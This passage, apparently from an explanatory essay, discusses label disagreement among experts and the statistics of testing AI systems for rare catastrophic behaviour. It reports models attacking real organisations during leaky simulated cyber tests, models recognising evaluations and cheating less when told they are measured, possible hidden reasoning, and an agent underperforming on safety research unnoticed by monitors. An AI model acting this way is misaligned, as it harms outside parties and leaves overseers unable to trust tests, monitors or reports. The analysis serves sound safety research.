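| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgements are inconsistent even though each doctor's are consistent. A developer who takes votes on each criterion will train the model to give this answer, while one who takes a vote on the whole answer will train the model to avoid it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Weighting the experts doesn't remove the dilemma and can add another problem. *REALM* (2026) describes a training method that quickly learns to ignore unreliable annotators. Such a method could treat an expert with an unusual but principled standard as careless.

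The second option is a written policy that experts follow in disputed cases, whatever their own preference. Labels become more consistent, and outsiders can read the policy and object to it. It suits small panels because a few experts can apply a clear rule reliably. But somebody has to choose the rule, and a bad one will bias every label in the same direction. Experts may also agree only because they are following the policy, so high agreement is not evidence that the policy is right. Definitions can also change within a study. Krause and colleagues used one definition of diabetic swelling of the retina for the photographs that tuned their system and a stricter one for those that tested it.

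The third is to keep every expert's label and train the model to predict how expert opinion divides. If the model predicts that 30% of doctors would send a patient to hospital, the developer can have it report that doctors differ or, more cautiously, recommend hospital whenever the figure exceeds 20%. Averaging the labels would have hidden that minority. However, the developer still has to choose the 20% threshold, which is itself a decision about standards.

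Keeping the spread of expert opinion also takes a lot of labels. If one of five doctors surveyed objects to an answer, the share of all such doctors who would object could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. For a dataset of safety ratings, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits. A developer can find 100 members of the public to rate whether a chatbot is polite, but probably not 100 specialists in a rare disease.

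With a small panel, a written policy is usually more practical for training, but the developer can still store each expert's labels. If the policy later changes to require, say, that a chatbot always recomm
end a doctor, the developer can work out new labels without rehiring the experts. This works only if the experts recorded whether each answer recommended a doctor, not just how good they thought it was.

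## What follows for dangerous behaviours that are rare or cannot be tested safely?

Good panels and well-worded questions help experts judge work that exists, but the worst things an AI system could do are rare or haven't happened yet, so experts mostly have no examples to judge. A developer can't give a new model control of a power grid to see whether it would cut off a city, and a label recorded after a real blackout would come too late to prevent it.

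### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, who helped develop amplification and debate, separates two problems in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than the developer needs to collect new data and retrain the system. For example, if an update makes a chatbot's recipes slightly worse, users complain, the developer labels the bad recipes and retrains the model, and little is lost.

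His definition depends on reaction time as well as harm. A faulty spam filter does little damage if a company retrains it every night, but a lot if nobody can change it for ten years.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions that pass before the developer can retrain on the results, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of

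$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

Suppose the constant is 1, a bad decision costs at most $1, and the delay is 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the limit is $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million, it is $1 million, or 1 cent per decision, so the average loss shrinks as the system keeps learning. But if a single decision could cost $1 billion, the limit over 100 million decisions would be $1 quadrillion, which is too high to offer any protection.

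Mathematicians can prove such limits for simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but can't prove it. The argument also assumes that the developer can tell how good each decision was, so the labelling problems in medicine and law remain even when stakes are low. Christiano warns that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong through many small steps that nobody understands. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on flawed approval made wrong answers harder for people to spot, which is hard to reconcile with a reader's comment below the post that the low-stakes problem is mostly solved.

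The other problem is handling catastrophes, where a system has to avoid a mistake that nobody has yet had the chance to label. Christiano admits he doesn't quite know how to define this problem.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of failing catastrophically in each use, and testers run $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ for which that chance is only 5%:

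$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.03%, which allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true number could also be zero, and testers can't tell from these results which is the case. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses, testers would need 300 million clean trials.

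A company might tolerate 30,000 failures if they are rude replies, but not if they are deleted databases. Developers therefore need more tests when the stakes are high, even if every result is easy to judge.

The bound is also too optimistic if judges miss failures or if the tests are too alike.

| 10,000 clean tests, if... | Equivalent number of good tests | Upper bound | Failures allowed in 100 million uses |
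|---|---|---|---|
| every assumption holds | 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| judges notice only 60% of failures | 6,000 | 0.05% | 50,000 |
| the tests are 100 situations, each repeated with changes that make no difference | 100 | 3% | 3 million |

Above all, the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A million test questions about cooking provide almost no evidence of what an agent will do with a company's passwords.

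### Getting more out of each test

A question that gets a harmless answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure each question's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular bad output. The riskiest question in a set of 1,000 will usually have a higher elicitation probability than the riskiest in a set of 100. They found that this growth is regular enough to predict the highest probability in much larger sets.

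Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in a million chance ($10^{-6}$) of producing the bad output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance ($10^{-4}$). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase. For 10,000 questions it would be about 2.67, or a chance of 1 in 460, and for 100,000 questions about 1.78, or 1 in 60. So a model could pass 1,000 tests without a single failure and still meet a question in real use that breaks it once in every 60 attempts. (In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten riskiest questions.)

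They tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Forecasts for the riskiest question were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. But across all combinations of models and sample sizes, the average error for that question was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. In most of the experiments, the researchers also tracked the probability of a telltale sentence or keyword, which is easier to measure than whether an answer would help someone make a weapon.

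The forecasts assume that test questions and real questions come from the same source, and that attackers don't change tactics when they fail. They also depend on the trend being visible in the tests. If a model misbehaves only when it sees something no tester has included, its probability of misbehaving may be near zero on every test question, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

To make tests resemble real use, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start from real conversations between users and an older OpenAI model (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They remove the older model's reply, have the new model write one, and count how often it misbehaves. They compare these forecasts with what happens after release. The forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 cases where a type of misbehaviour had become at least 1.5 times more or less common. A standard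 set of prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, got it right in 7. Such prompts are useful for finding failures, but they are a poor guide to how often users will see those failures.

The forecasts were less impressive when compared with simply assuming that nothing would change. They were closer in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. The worst forecast was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulated software and the real thing.

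Replaying conversations doesn't solve the problem of rare catastrophes either. As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model with new abilities.

They suggest testing risky situations more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Suppose an agent can delete a live database in only 1 of every 10,000 conversations. If 10,000 tests all come from those conversations and none leads to a deletion, the upper bound on deletions is 0.03% of those conversations, or 3 in 100 million conversations overall. The same number of randomly chosen tests, also with no deletions, would give an upper bound of 30,000 in 100 million. The tighter bound depends on knowing every situation in which a deletion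 is possible.

An older approach is to have people search for a system's failures and then train the system on what they find. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues trained a filter to block story continuations in which someone gets injured. Contractors searched for injuries that the filter missed, and the researchers retrained it on these examples. Afterwards, contractors needed longer to find new examples. The search time measures how hard the system is to break deliberately, but it doesn't give a failure rate. The approach also depends on the searchers being able to imagine the failures that matter.

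### When the simulation isn't sealed

Researchers study acts that are too dangerous to permit by building an imitation setting, such as a fake company network for an agent to attack. They have to assume that the model will behave there as it would in a real setting, and that nothing it does there can affect anyone outside.

The second assumption failed in 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software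 or suppliers they trust.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since the original incident shows that a model can wrongly believe it is in one.

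The need to test safely then limits what testers can learn. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most of its evaluations about two months later, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

Anthropic had similar trouble with tests from an outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

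An act can be extremely rare overall and still be common when a model has the opportunity. The figure of four in 481 million transcripts is therefore not a failure rate. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts, about 2%, contained even preliminary signs of internet access, such as a web address, and most of those probably gave the model no reason to attack anyone. In the AISI test, which offered both a reason and a connection, the model overstepped in 21% of runs.

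### Does suspecting a test change what a model does?

A simulation also loses value if the model recognises it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

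A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and testers would have less cause for concern if it did so just as often in real use. Williams and colleagues compared the two settings for one older model, GPT-5.2. Its written reasoning revealed awareness of an alignment test in 26.8% of samples from tests for scheming, but in 0.018% of real conversations. When they asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replaying real conversations therefore seems to remove most of the clues that a model is being tested.

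It is harder to remove every clue that a scene is invented. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can identify a text's author from subtle signs, so a model might recognise a test from signs that no human reviewer would check.

In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use. If it suspected 96% of 10,000 tests, only the other 400 would provide evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.75%, which allows 750,000 failures in 100 million uses. However, the available evidence on behaviour doesn't show a pattern this simple.

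The clearest sign of a harmful effect comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). peralice placed Anthropic's models in a scenario that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of a benchmark of such traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. This suggests that a low cheating rate on traps could falsely reassure a developer. However, peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

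Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied made worse decisions in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate a lot, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions. These results may not conflict with peralice's, because the line peralice added also hinted at what the test measured. A model's guess about what the testers want could matter more than whether it suspects a test.

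OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks how such guesses developed during the training of its model o3. Over one stage, which included no alignment training, the share of alignment-test samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Earlier work had shown that these thoughts affected how often o3 misbehaved. Yet its overall rate of misbehaviour showed no clear trend over the stage, and o3 reasoned about graders and monitors both when it behaved well and when it misbehaved.

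Later training cut o3's misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7% in a test that tempted it to falsify records, and cut its reasoning about graders and monitors from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing that reasoning down.

Developers could accept models that recognise tests if the models behaved the same whether or not they suspected one. cheema calls this evaluation invariance and notes that Anthropic asks for it in its constitution for Claude. Checking for it requires comparing a model's behaviour with and without that suspicion.

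### Are catastrophic acts easy to recognise?

On a more hopeful view, labels should be more plentiful and reliable for the worst acts than for, say, the tone of a condolence letter. Catastrophes may be rare, but people usually agree that they are bad. Developers can invent thousands of scenarios in which an agent wipes a hospital's records or attacks a stranger's computer, and almost anyone can label them correctly for very little money.

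The reply works well when the harm is visible in the act itself, as with open sabotage, plainly destructive commands and attacks on outsiders. These are high-stakes cases that are easy to judge. For some other acts, the reply works only if the judge sees enough of the context.

| Behaviour | What a judge needs | Are reliable labels easy to get? |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping a live database without permission | The command and the instructions | Yes |
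| Attacking an outside company's computers | The action and the limits of the task | Yes |
| Quoting an approval that the user never gave | The whole conversation | Yes, with the full record |
| Recommending a slightly wrong dose in a long report | Medical knowledge and the patient's history | Only from specialists with time |
| Choosing a safety test that misses the main danger | A correct view of what the danger is | Often not |

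Even where labels are easy to get, they don't guarantee good behaviour. Anyone could see that Mythos 5 shouldn't attack people who had nothing to do with its task. The difficulty is getting good conduct to transfer from invented scenarios to the situations a model actually meets.

Software can also try to stop recognisable acts as they happen. Suppose agents issue 100 million commands, 1,000 of which are destructive, and a monitor catches 99% of the destructive ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It stops 990 destructive commands and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only 1% of its alarms are real. If a person spends a minute on each alarm, the reviews take about 1,700 hours. Saving 990 databases would justify that time, as long as reviewers keep paying attention despite so many false alarms. The other ten destructive commands still get through, so the developer also needs backups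 that the agent can't reach.

Subtle harm needn't involve anything that looks destructive. An agent aiming for a favourable result in a safety study, or just working carelessly, can pick a slightly easier test or dismiss an awkward result as noise. Monitors can miss this, as OpenAI's mostly did when GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to verify and as more capable models gain more ways to misbehave.

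Some subtle harms are still low-stakes in Christiano's sense. If a chatbot gives millions of people slightly bad advice about sleep, no single answer matters much, and a developer who tracks how users fare can discover the problem and retrain the model. But if a flawed study persuades a company to release a dangerous model, the company may not be able to learn from repeated mistakes, because the first could be enough to cause a disaster.

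Reviewing more studies wouldn't help much if reviewers miss most of the flaws. Suppose they notice only 1% of the serious flaws in AI-written safety studies. If they read 10,000 studies and find nothing wrong, they learn only as much as they would from 100 perfect reviews, and up to 3% of the studies could still be seriously flawed. If they can't notice such flaws at all, any share of the studies could be flawed.
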